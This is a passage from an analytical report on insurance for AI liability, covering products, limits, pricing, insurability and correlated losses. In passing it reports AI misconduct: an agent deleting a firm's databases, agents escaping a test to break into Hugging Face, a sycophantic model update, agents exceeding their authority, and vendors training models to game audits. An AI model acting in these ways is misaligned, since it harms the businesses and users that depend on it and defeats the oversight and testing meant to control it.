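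AIUC's model partly answers Weil's objection to verifiers whom developers choose and pay. If a lax audit lets a dangerous agent through, the insurers behind AIUC lose money. But they can lose no more than the limit on each policy, so their incentive to investigate a possible billion-dollar accident is much weaker.

The following products have a published limit for each customer.

| Product | What makes it pay | Highest limit | Intended buyers | Who bears the loss |
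|---|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure | A model misses its agreed performance level | $50 million | AI vendors and businesses with their own models | Munich Re |
| Mosaic's aiSure | The same | 15 million (euros, US or Canadian dollars) | AI developers and vendors | Mosaic and Munich Re |
| Testudo | An outsider's claim over AI output | $9.25 million | Users of generative AI | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |
| Armilla liability | AI errors, including those of agents | $25 million | Businesses deploying AI | Chaucer and Axis Capital |
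| AIUC | An AI agent causes harm | $50 million | Vendors and users of agents | Insurers at Lloyd's |

### Additions to cyber policies, and a new policy for small firms

Other insurers have added AI wording to policies they already sell. AXA XL introduced a generative AI endorsement for its cyber policy in October 2024, and Coalition has included AI wording in its basic cyber policy since 2025, according to Leung and colleagues. CSIS reports that CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. These additions make a claim easier to win, but payouts usually count toward the main policy's limit, so the additions may not increase the money available.

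Some of these products are also narrow. According to IAPP, Coalition's deepfake endorsement covers forensic analysis, legal help with removing the fake, and crisis communications, but not money lost to the fraud. Google Cloud offers its customers an AI endorsement with cover from Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re. Leung and colleagues could not classify it as covering any particular threat because the insurers' public materials name none.

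Cowbell, a cyber insurer, plans to start selling a separate policy on 1 January 2027 for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. According to the National Law Review, the policy pays after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing unsafe output. It can pay for misdirected transactions, runaway usage charges and "LLMjacking", in which criminals run up an AI bill on somebody else's account. It can also pay outsiders' claims for discrimination, copyright infringement or injury.

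This trigger would suit a company like PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its databases, because it would not have to compare the agent to a rogue employee. The company would still need to check whether the policy pays to restore lost data, and how much.

### Injuries, faulty foundation models and widespread failures

AI policies differ in whether they cover bodily injury. Cowbell's policy may cover it. Whether Testudo's does depends on which Verisk form its wording matches, because one of the three forms excludes only claims such as libel. Munich Re says vendors can use aiSure to compensate clients for legal liabilities that follow directly from AI errors, so an injury claim might qualify through the vendor's guarantee. Some insurers deal with physical harm more directly. Apollo, for example, covers autonomous systems, and in March 2026 it and Marsh announced an insurance programme for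 Uber's autonomous vehicles.

A policy may also cover less than its title suggests. Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies insure only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Suppose the pharmacy chain declares its prescription checker, and the vendor later replaces the underlying model. If the new model then hurts patients, the insurer could argue that the chain never declared it. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. An insurer could try to apply that exclusion to almost any large language model, since even Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control a given output.

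Coverage is least clear when a fault starts in a foundation model. A frontier developer might release a faulty update that causes bad prescriptions at hundreds of pharmacy chains. Each chain could claim on its own policy, but Leung and colleagues coded AIUC's and Apollo's products as silent on this risk. They found no public product that covers the combined losses of many customers. A chain might therefore be covered for harm to its own patients, while its insurer had no AI-specific protection against claims from all the other chains.

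### How much cover there really is

There are fewer independent sources of money than brands, because some insurers back more than one. Munich Re backs aiSure, Mosaic's version of it, a small-business policy from its subsidiary HSB, and part of the Google Cloud programme. Apollo backs Testudo and sells its own cover for autonomous systems. Chaucer backs Armilla and offers hallucination cover.

A business that bought the maximum cover from Munich Re, AIUC, Armilla and Testudo would have $134.25 million in total, but it would be unlikely to collect all of that for one accident. For example, a biased hiring tool might lead to a lawsuit and a claim on Testudo's policy while still meeting the accuracy target in Munich Re's aiSure guarantee.

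Limits also do not show how many customers have bought the policies, what they paid, or whether anyone has collected. Total premiums and paid claims would measure the market much better, but in their announcements sellers mostly advertise limits and lists of risks. The Gallagher survey of AI losses does not help, because it did not separate AI-specific policies from ordinary ones. Testudo's George Lewin-Smith told S&P Global that generative AI cover is a "fairly unique niche".

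In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% expressed a need for AI cover, according to CSIS, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These answers didn't commit them to buying it, and an insurer might charge far more than an extra 10% to cover a hospital that lets AI prescribe drugs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have

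Frontier developers buy the same ordinary policies as other large companies, along with some specialist AI cover. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialist policies to the biggest AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, since even a small policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. The reassurance is modest because an insurer has little financial reason to look for accidents that would cost more than the policy's limit.

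The $300 million figure for OpenAI comes from the Financial Times, which reported in October 2025 that the company had arranged up to that much cover for emerging AI risks with Aon's help. According to Insurance Journal (2025), another source said the amount was significantly lower, but everyone the Financial Times spoke to agreed that it fell far short of the possible losses. CSIS relied on the $300 million figure in 2026 without mentioning the dispute. The figure is best read as an upper estimate. It is more than a year old and may not include OpenAI's ordinary business policies.

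According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI was also considering paying claims with money from its investors, who had by then put in about $60 billion in total. The company had already spent some of that money.

Anthropic is funding at least part of its $1.5 billion settlement with its own money. The settlement compensates authors whose books the company had downloaded from pirate libraries, at roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. A federal judge had ruled that training a model on books could be fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

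Anthropic might have had to pay most of the settlement itself even if insurers had offered unlimited cover, because an insurer could have argued that Anthropic knew the books were pirated and so caused the harm on purpose. The settlement is therefore weaker evidence that insurance for AI is too small than it is often taken to be.

Anthropic could afford the settlement. On 30 June 2026 it held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the registration statement for its stock market flotation, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The settlement equals a little over 1% of that total. For a loss of this size, Anthropic's own funds protect victims much better than any AI insurance on sale.

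However, much of the money is needed for other expenses. thezvi also quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Its cash and investments would cover two to three years of those payments. If a disaster cut off Anthropic's revenue, the victims might have to compete with its cloud suppliers for what was left.

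Anthropic warns in its registration statement that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. It also calls the market for AI-specific cover "nascent and evolving" and says it may be unable to buy some cover on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

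Companies preparing to sell shares routinely list many risks, partly because shareholders can sue over any they leave out, so Anthropic's warning is not a forecast that insurers will refuse to pay. It is still useful evidence because Anthropic is a potential buyer of insurance and, unlike the brokers and AI insurers who make similar statements, earns nothing from selling it.

### Why a captive does not spread the loss

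OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. CSIS says Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives since the 2010s for some of their cyber and platform liabilities.

Suppose a developer puts $500 million into a captive, an insurer it owns, and one of its AI agents then does $400 million of damage to a hospital network. The captive pays the hospitals, but the money came from the developer, so the developer and its captive are together $400 million poorer. With an outside insurer, the developer would have lost only its premium and retention, and the insurer would have paid the rest from its own capital and other customers' premiums. If the damage were $2 billion, the captive would run out after $500 million and the developer would owe the other $1.5 billion.

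CSIS therefore calls a captive a "balance sheet partition". A captive still sets money aside before an accident, when the parent might otherwise spend it on computing power, and it can bring tax advantages. It also leaves the developer with a stronger reason to be careful than outside insurance would, because the loss stays inside the group.

A captive can spread part of a loss by buying reinsurance. If a reinsurer agreed to pay half of every claim, it would pay $200 million of the hospitals' $400 million. But the captive would then depend on outside insurers again, and a reinsurer reluctant to cover AI risk is unlikely to be more willing because a captive is asking. If each frontier developer relied on its own captive without reinsurance, it would bear its losses alone, and its customers would find it no easier to buy cover.

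### The limits beside the losses

The next table compares the highest specialist limit, $50 million, and OpenAI's reported maximum, $300 million, with losses of different sizes. It ignores retentions and assumes that the policies cover the whole claim. The $110 million loss is CSIS's figure for a defamation claim against Google over its AI-written search summaries. The last two losses are the ones used earlier to test whether frontier developers could pay.

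| Loss | Size band | Share a $50 million policy could pay | Share $300 million of cover could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million award against the pharmacy chain | Tower-scale | 100% | 100% |
| $110 million claim against Google | Tower-scale | 45% | 100% |
| $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement | Market-scale | 3.3% | 20% |
| $20 billion liability | Market-scale | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion disaster | Societal-scale | 0.005% | 0.03% |

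Specialist AI insurance can therefore pay for many accidents at a single deployer, if the policy's wording covers them. It would pay for almost none of a market-scale loss, and victims would depend mainly on the defendant's own wealth.

### Who says that billions cannot be bought

Nearly everyone who speaks publicly about the market agrees with Lewin-Smith that the largest developers cannot buy billions of dollars of cover. Nick Studer of Marsh said there was "too little capacity" for every part of the risk from the AI boom, but added that this was changing. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers do not yet have enough capacity for the companies that provide frontier models.

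All three have a commercial interest in the subject, since Marsh and Aon earn money by finding cover for clients who worry about gaps, and Testudo sells AI insurance. But Lewin-Smith's remark is more than a sales pitch, because Testudo offers at most $9.25 million of cover and has declined to insure model developers. Anthropic's registration statement supports the same conclusion from the buyer's side. It is less certain that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, because nobody has quoted them a price for it.

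Insurers do take risks of this size in established lines such as property insurance, where a single large company can buy several billion dollars of cover, according to CSIS. Insurers are also competing to cover AI data centres, which Aon calls its "biggest ever opportunity". A developer may therefore find it much easier to insure a data centre than to insure against the harm its models do to other people.

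Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover roughly $20 billion for one company. OpenAI's reported cover is at most 1.5% of that, which is further evidence that the shortage so far is due more to how little insurers are willing to risk on AI liability than to how much money they have.

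## Whether insurers can put a price on AI risk

Insurers often explain their caution about AI liability by saying that they do not know what to charge.

### What goes into a premium

An insurer builds a premium from three amounts:

*premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for capital and uncertainty*

The expected loss is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average size. Expenses include commission, staff and the cost of handling claims. The insurer also has to hold capital because claims can exceed premiums in a bad year, and the premium includes a return for the investors who supply that capital.

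In the pharmacy example, the primary insurer covers the $10 million above the chain's retention. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a claim that uses up the whole layer. The insurer holds $1 million of capital against the policy, and its investors want a 10% annual return on that capital.

| Part of the premium | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2% of $10 million | $200,000 |
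| Expenses | assumed | $80,000 |
| Return on capital | 10% of $1 million | $100,000 |
| Premium | | $380,000 |

This calculation treats the 2% as known. Suppose the insurer sells the same policy to 1,000 similar chains. After expenses it has $300 million left, enough to pay 30 claims. If the 2% is right and the claims are independent, it can expect about 20 claims a year, and more than 30 in only about one year in a hundred. If the true chance is 4%, it will face about 40 claims in an ordinary year and lose $100 million.

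Selling more policies evens out bad luck, but it multiplies the cost of a wrong estimate. To be safe at 4%, an insurer would have to charge $580,000, over 50% more, even though nothing about the customer had changed. It could also sell less cover, as most insurers have done with AI.

### Berliner's criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner published criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied nine of them to generative AI in their report for the Geneva Association.

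| Criterion | What insurers need | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, in a predictable pattern | Hard to judge where nobody has systematically checked the system's output |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can survive the worst case | Serious problem: failures in healthcare or finance could threaten insurers' solvency |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Serious problem: fines and misinformation could make typical losses high |
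| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to measure, across many similar customers | Hard to estimate now, but probably frequent enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer does not know much more than the insurer | Serious problem: insurers struggle to verify how customers manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers the insurer's costs, and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps beyond what small firms can pay |
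| Acceptable limits | Customers find the cover large enough | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | The cover complies with the law | Unsettled copyright, liability and AI rules make cover hard to define |

Only actuarial criteria, the first five in the table, received the worst grade, "violation of insurability under traditional insurance models". In their research summary, Jia and colleagues single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS's list of failures has loss frequency in place of average loss. Jia and colleagues are more hopeful about frequency, because more use of AI will produce more claims for insurers to learn from.

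Accounts also differ on how many criteria there are. Leung and colleagues count eight, leaving out legal permissibility, and then merge them into six.

Jia and colleagues call their grading subjective and offer it as a basis for discussion. Their verdict on average losses seems the least supported of the three, because they also say insurers lack the historical data to estimate an average. The verdict on information asymmetry has better support, since underwriters themselves report the problem.

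The grades apply to generative AI. Jia and colleagues think older kinds of AI, which classify or predict within a defined task, meet the criteria fairly well. A system that only scores prescriptions as safe or dangerous should therefore be easier to insure than a chatbot that discusses medicines with patients. Even for generative AI, Jia and colleagues advise insurers to start with pilot products instead of waiting for perfect data.

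### What buyers would pay and what underwriters know

In February 2025, the Geneva Association surveyed 600 insurance buyers, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover. The sample is biased towards that answer, because respondents had to use generative AI at work and to have bought or renewed business insurance in the past three years.

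Carrier Management reads the survey's charts as showing that about half of respondents would pay 10–20% more for their organisation's insurance, and that over 15% would pay more than that. If the pharmacy chain spends $1 million a year on all its insurance, an extra 10–20% is $100,000 to $200,000, which is not enough for the $380,000 policy in the example. Jia and colleagues call the stated willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise interpreting it cautiously. Among firms with up to 20 employees, fewer than 40% would pay even 10% more.

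More than 60% of medium and large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI. Many of them may be right, because many policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI, but this belief gives them less reason to buy a separate policy.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that manage syndicates at Lloyd's, surveyed its members in mid-2025 and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. The survey listed 65 possible AI losses and asked members to assess the ones they knew about, but only four received enough answers to analyse.

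| Loss scenario | How plausible (out of 5) | How large (out of 5) | Overall impact (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's client bad advice | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction takes computer systems offline | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car injures its passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| A product designed or made by AI needs a recall | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

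The underwriters' concern was moderate at most. In the scenario about bad advice, however, 58% thought a loss might reach the full policy limit. No scenario drew more than 19 responses, so 58% is about 11 people.

The Lloyd's Market Association's survey scores are opinions, because the Association had no claims data to collect. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer, and the Association describes insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI". In the Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026), David Powell, its head of technical underwriting, said that underwriters were already seeing early signs of how AI could contribute to future claims.

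Trout and colleagues use the survey to argue that underwriters are complacent. Nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, whereas in a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the underwriters were judging many kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, and a firm may control a simple chatbot well without having any system for governing agents. The full survey results show even more confidence than Trout and colleagues report. Another 37% of responses rated customers' controls as good enough to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and only 18% called them inadequate. Underwriters collect so little information about customers' AI that the basis for this confidence is unclear.

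### Few records, and losses of very different sizes

AI has caused insured losses, but insurers may not be able to identify them in their claims records. A claims handler could record a faulty AI diagnosis as malpractice without noting that AI was involved.

CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. The database would follow the model of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and other aviation staff report mistakes confidentially. CSIS considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations and thinks the other three depend on it.

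Trout and colleagues also want the government to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents. They want insurers to pool their private claims records, as some do for cyber losses. They cite the Closed Claims Project as a precedent, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop advice on safer practice. They credit the project with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get.

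An insurer cannot calculate a probability from a count of incidents alone, however. A hundred dangerous prescriptions is a rate of one in 10,000 if AI systems checked a million prescriptions that year, but one in 10 million if they checked a billion. The insurer also needs to know how much customers used the systems and how much each incident cost. A database would help most with common failures, because it would have no reports of a catastrophe that has not happened.

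AI losses vary enormously in size. Air Canada paid about C$812 for its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for copying books, more than two million times as much. Suppose an insurer has paid 10,000 claims of $600 each. One more claim, for $1.5 billion, would raise the average to about $150,000, so an insurer that had based its premiums on the small claims alone would have charged about 1/250 of what it needed.

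A limit protects the insurer from most of this error. If no policy paid more than $10 million, the extra claim would raise the average to only about $1,600, less than three times what the insurer charged. Insurers therefore have a good reason to keep limits low while they learn, but low limits leave the rest of a large loss with the customer or the victims.

Anthropic's settlement is of limited use for estimating future AI losses because it concerned how the company obtained books, not anything a model did. Trout and colleagues find that AI failures have become more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. But the lawsuits are allegations, and some of the worst cases may have arisen because more people were using chatbots in 2025.

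### Customers the insurer cannot see

Even with good records of past losses, insurers would have trouble because they know too little about their customers. Suppose half the pharmacy chains check their AI system's work carefully and have a 1% chance of a $10 million claim each year, while the other half are careless and have a 3% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $380,000, the price for an average risk of 2%.

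A careful chain should pay only $280,000, so it may go without cover rather than pay more. If all the careful chains leave, the insurer must charge the careless ones $480,000 to cover its costs. Economists call this adverse selection. The Geneva survey found a possible sign of it, as the firms that used generative AI most often or had already suffered severe failures were keenest to buy cover.

Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the report by Jia and colleagues, says a customer's AI risk is harder to assess than its cyber risk. Cyber insurers can often judge a company's security from public data, but AI systems mostly run inside companies, where outsiders cannot observe them. Asaka adds that a general-purpose model can answer almost any question, so even a detailed application form may not reveal everything a customer's staff will use it for.

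Insurers can make disclosure a condition of cover. Jia and colleagues suggest compulsory audits, reporting duties and restrictions on how customers use a model. These measures should work better for a single system declared to the insurer than for a workforce that uses chatbots all day.

### Models that change before the claims arrive

Insurers usually enter a new market with low coverage limits, collect claims data and then expand. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times during a lawsuit that took three years to settle. When the insurer learned what the claim cost, agents could be handling tasks about 500 times as long as those of the agent that caused it.

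Losses do not necessarily grow in proportion to the length of the task. Trout and colleagues find that newer models are more accurate and better behaved on published tests, but that their consistency and robustness are improving more slowly than their capabilities. Insurers relying on old claims could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk of a new agent.

Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers with years of claims data will soon lose their advantage over newcomers. This conclusion favors AIUC, the newcomer that employs Trout, and it is only partly true. Records from older models are of little use for predicting how often a newer one will fail, but they remain useful for estimating the cost of a failure. For example, the cost of treating a poisoned patient does not depend on which model approved the prescription.

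### Pricing from tests and usage

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, proposes that underwriters test the customer's agent, hire people to attack it, and deliberately break parts of the surrounding system to see how it copes. They would also examine the customer's safeguards and staff training. Insurers would use the test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" to help set the price, with discounts for features that make an accident less likely. Model providers could supply figures on how heavily the customer uses the agent. Because agents change, insurers would repeat the tests during the policy.

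AIUC-1, the standard behind AIUC's certification scheme, links audit results to the price of a policy. That link is useful only if the audits test for something relevant to the losses the policy covers.

If the insurer runs the pharmacy chain's prescription checker on 10,000 dangerous drug combinations and it wrongly approves 20, its miss rate is 0.2%. Usage data show that the chain receives 5,000 dangerous prescriptions a year, so the checker should miss about ten. If pharmacists catch nine of those, one patient is harmed. At an average cost of $200,000 per patient, the expected loss is $200,000 a year.

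Only the first of these numbers comes from the test. Usage records supply the second, and the insurer still needs evidence on how well pharmacists catch mistakes and what an injury costs. If the pharmacy chain persuaded its pharmacists to catch 19 mistakes in 20, its expected loss would halve without any change to the model, and an insurer that looked only at test scores would miss the reduction.

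Munich Re prices its long-running aiSure policy using a model's measured error rate, which suggests that the method is commercially workable for frequent errors. Frank Schmid of the reinsurer Gen Re says in a comment for Jia and colleagues that people can judge a generative AI application by how well it predicts, even though they do not understand how it works inside.

An older precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Its tests helped them tell safe equipment from unsafe. Certified electrical equipment does not normally change after it leaves the factory, but a vendor can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight, which may leave the customer with a certificate for a system it no longer uses.

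### What tests cannot show

Twenty failures in 10,000 tests give a reasonably good estimate of the failure rate. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.12% and 0.31%, which puts the pharmacy chain's expected loss between $120,000 and $310,000. An insurer can price a policy using that range, provided the test cases resemble the prescriptions the chain receives.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. If a system passes all 10,000 tests, an insurer can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about three in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that a medical chatbot gives a lethal answer less than once in a million times would take about three million tests without a lethal answer. The insurer might have to repeat the tests after a major update.

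Deliberately attacking a system finds rare failures faster, but it does not show how often they will occur. If auditors get past an agent's safeguards in 5% of attempts, the insurer still does not know how many criminals will try, or how skilled they will be. Vendors that know the test can also train their models to pass it, and the score will then improve more than the agent's behaviour in use.

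Testers may also not anticipate the event that matters. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Insurers can now check for this kind of escape, but they could not have estimated its probability beforehand from earlier agents' scores on tests of something else.

An insurer also can't tell from testing one customer's agent how many other customers would suffer from the same fault. Trout and colleagues accept this limit and advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with a failure at an upstream model provider.

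### Insurers that priced risks without data

Insurers have sold cover for rare disasters before, with very little data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* has case studies of insurers pricing nuclear, terrorism, pandemic and cyber risks. If they could set a premium for a reactor accident, a shortage of past claims is not enough reason to refuse to cover AI. But a premium that customers will pay may still be wrong, and the article notes that critics accuse insurers of underpricing risks to win business.

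American insurers began covering commercial nuclear reactors in 1957, when the industry had barely started. They agreed to pay up to $60 million per reactor for harm to the public, and the federal government promised up to $500 million above that, so the insurers had to price only the first $60 million of a loss. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they paid about $70 million in liability claims and related costs. Cleaning up the plant cost about $1 billion. Property insurers paid roughly $300 million of that, and the owners, electricity customers, governments and other utilities paid most of the rest.

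Nobody can yet say whether the nuclear premiums were accurate. American reactors have run for about 5,000 years combined, with one accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. That record is consistent with a true rate between one such accident in 900 reactor-years and one in 200,000. The highest charge for expected losses that fits the record is therefore more than 200 times the lowest.

Terrorism insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism within ordinary commercial property policies and charged nothing extra, much as they have treated AI under silent cover. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion, and reinsurers bore most of that. Reinsurers then withdrew from the risk, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share future losses. Insurers have charged for terrorism cover since then, but no attack has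 triggered the federal programme, so they have not had to cover a loss of that size at those prices.

In one well-known success for pandemic cover, the organisers of the Wimbledon tennis championships reportedly paid about £1.5 million a year for insurance that included pandemics, and received about £114 million when they cancelled the 2020 tournament. The annual premium was a little over 1% of the payout, as if the insurer expected to pay at most once in 75 years. That was a sensible price, given that the severe pandemics of 1918 and 2020 were about a century apart.

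Few businesses had such cover. American insurers had introduced a standard exclusion for losses from viruses in 2006, and businesses, workers and governments bore most of the economic cost of Covid-19.

These cases show that insurers can quote a price for a capped share of a risk they cannot measure well. They have done the same for AI, with specialist limits of up to $50 million. But better probability estimates might not make $20 billion of cover for a frontier developer much cheaper. If experts put the yearly chance of a full $20 billion loss between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, the expected loss would be between $200,000 and $20 million a year.

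The capital would cost far more. If the insurers set aside only a tenth of the limit, and relied for the rest on capital that also supports unrelated risks, a 10% return would cost $200 million a year. Even a hundredfold disagreement about the probability would change the premium by only about 10%. Anthropic, with annualised revenue above $65 billion, could afford the premium. But the insurers would have to accept that a single event could cost them as much as they would collect in nearly a century of premiums.

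## Many losses from one failure: how large an AI catastrophe could be for insurers

A $20 billion policy for one developer would expose insurers to a very large loss from a single customer. Insurers usually prefer to sell smaller policies to many customers, who are unlikely to all have accidents in the same year. But one faulty AI model could cause accidents at thousands of businesses at once.

### Why pooling works, and when it fails

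Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects 100 claims, costing $100 million. The actual total will differ from year to year, and the standard deviation measures how far it typically strays from the average. The square of the standard deviation is the variance:

*variance of the total = Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)*

Here N is the number of policies and σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy, about $99,500 in this example. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if customers' losses are independent and 1 if they always happen together.

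If losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so the total will rarely exceed $130 million. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about $315 million, more than three times the claims the insurer expects, because the formula multiplies the correlation by 9,999.

| Correlation | Standard deviation with 10,000 policies | As a share of expected claims | The same share with 1 million policies |
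|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 10% | 1% |
| 0.001 | $33 million | 33% | 31% |
| 0.01 | $100 million | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | $315 million | 315% | 315% |

The last column shows that selling more policies makes an insurer safer when losses are independent, but hardly helps when the correlation between them is 0.01 or more.

An insurer can't tell how bad its worst year could be from the correlation between claims alone. Suppose it has 10,000 customers and each claim is for $1 million. Each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a shared fault hits every customer, and otherwise each customer has a 0.9% chance of a claim. The correlation is about 0.1. In 999 years out of 1,000, the insurer pays about $90 million, and its records look as they would if the claims were independent. In the remaining year, every customer claims and the bill is $10 billion. Now suppose instead that each year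 there is a one-in-ten chance that a tenth of the customers claim, and that there are no claims in other years. The correlation is nearly the same, but the worst bill is about $1 billion.

An insurer could therefore collect decades of AI claims without learning which of these pools it has, so it has to look directly for shared causes.

### Where AI losses could build up

Insurers call the build-up of many losses from one cause accumulation. For AI, the most discussed source is the small number of companies that supply foundation models. Trout and colleagues give Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined share of 80%, but this figure is uncertain. They describe it as a share of deployments in one place and a share of the market in another, and they say nobody systematically tracks what percentage of AI agents depend on these three providers.

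The figure also combines three companies that would not normally fail together. If they shared the 80% equally, a fault at one would affect at most 27% of deployments. In the example pool, that is about 2,700 customers and $2.7 billion.

An ordinary update can spread a fault. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, found that the model was reinforcing some users' delusions, and reversed the change about a week later. Every business using the updated model would have received the change at roughly the same time, without altering anything itself.

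Businesses that use different models may still share other technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that AI agents run on, according to Trout and colleagues. They also describe a flaw that could have exposed customer records through any agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for CyberCube, a firm that models cyber losses, predicts that programmers who write code with AI will rely on the same code libraries, so a flaw in one library would affect more companies.

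Some victims of an AI catastrophe might not use AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If criminals obtained such a model without its safeguards, they could attack anyone with an unpatched computer. An insurer that counted only customers who use AI would miss most of this exposure.

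A legal ruling can cause many losses at once without any technical fault. If an appeals court decided that chatbots were products, many companies could face stricter liability on the same day, and switching model providers would not help them. Trout and colleagues note that the American liability insurance market nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because courts changed legal doctrine in ways insurers had not predicted.

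The least understood source of such losses is interaction between AI agents. Agents that each work acceptably alone could together set off a feedback loop, as trading algorithms have done in sudden stock market crashes. In a mild example from 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an evil character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the character easier to bring back. Trout and colleagues expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time. They know of no such failure that has caused a catastrophic loss.

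Insurers find this exposure difficult to count. Laux and colleagues explain that a scan from outside can show that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what it uses Claude for. One failure can also lead to claims on several kinds of policy. If a faulty model harms the pharmacy chain's patients, the patients may sue the chain, and its shareholders may sue the directors. An insurer that sold the chain both liability and directors' cover could pay twice, even if separate departments approved the policies.

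### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, grounding planes and closing businesses. The outage did not involve AI, but it is the best-measured recent case of one software fault hitting many businesses.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct loss from the CrowdStrike outage to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. Airlines lost the most, an average of $143 million each, while manufacturers lost an average of about $6 million each. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to pay no more than 10–20% of the $5.4 billion.

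Worldwide estimates of the insured loss are also low. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2024) expected between $300 million and $1 billion, and CyberCube between $400 million and $1.5 billion. The total damage is less certain. Digital Watch's summary of *Financial Times* reporting gives about $15 billion, while Trout and colleagues cite estimates of tens of billions of dollars for the United States alone. If the total was $15 billion, insurers paid for between 2% and 10% of it.

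The insured share was small partly because large companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss themselves and had bought policies with low limits. Cyber policies also usually cover lost business only after a waiting period of four to 12 hours. CrowdStrike issued a fix quickly, so many companies were working again before their cover began. A year later, people in the cyber insurance industry told Insurance Insider US that the financial effect on insurers had been negligible.

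Guy Carpenter found that the outage affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. In the example pool, that would be fewer than 100 of the 10,000 customers, about as many as claim in an ordinary year. That is too few to support CSIS's claim that the outage showed how one fault can effectively turn a thousand small customers into "one large insured".

Insurers have also been able to afford other shared failures. CyberCube estimated the insured loss from an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025 at $38 million to $581 million, and thought the lower end more likely. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, is the costliest cyberattack for insurers so far. It cost them more than $3 billion, according to S&P Global.

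These events are a good guide to an outage at a model provider, which customers would notice immediately and the provider would hurry to fix, but a poor guide to a model that keeps running and gives wrong answers. Trout and colleagues warn that AI agents often fail this way, making plausible mistakes while appearing to work normally. If a faulty update led a model to approve dangerous prescriptions for three months, a waiting period would not protect the pharmacy chains' liability insurers, and fixing the model quickly once the error was found would not undo the patients' injuries.

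### What the published scenarios estimate

A catastrophe can have three different costs. Direct damage is the harm to people, property and data. The insured loss is the part insurers have to pay. Lost output is the goods and services the economy fails to produce afterwards. Published scenarios often report lost output, which is usually the largest of the three and the least useful for predicting claims.

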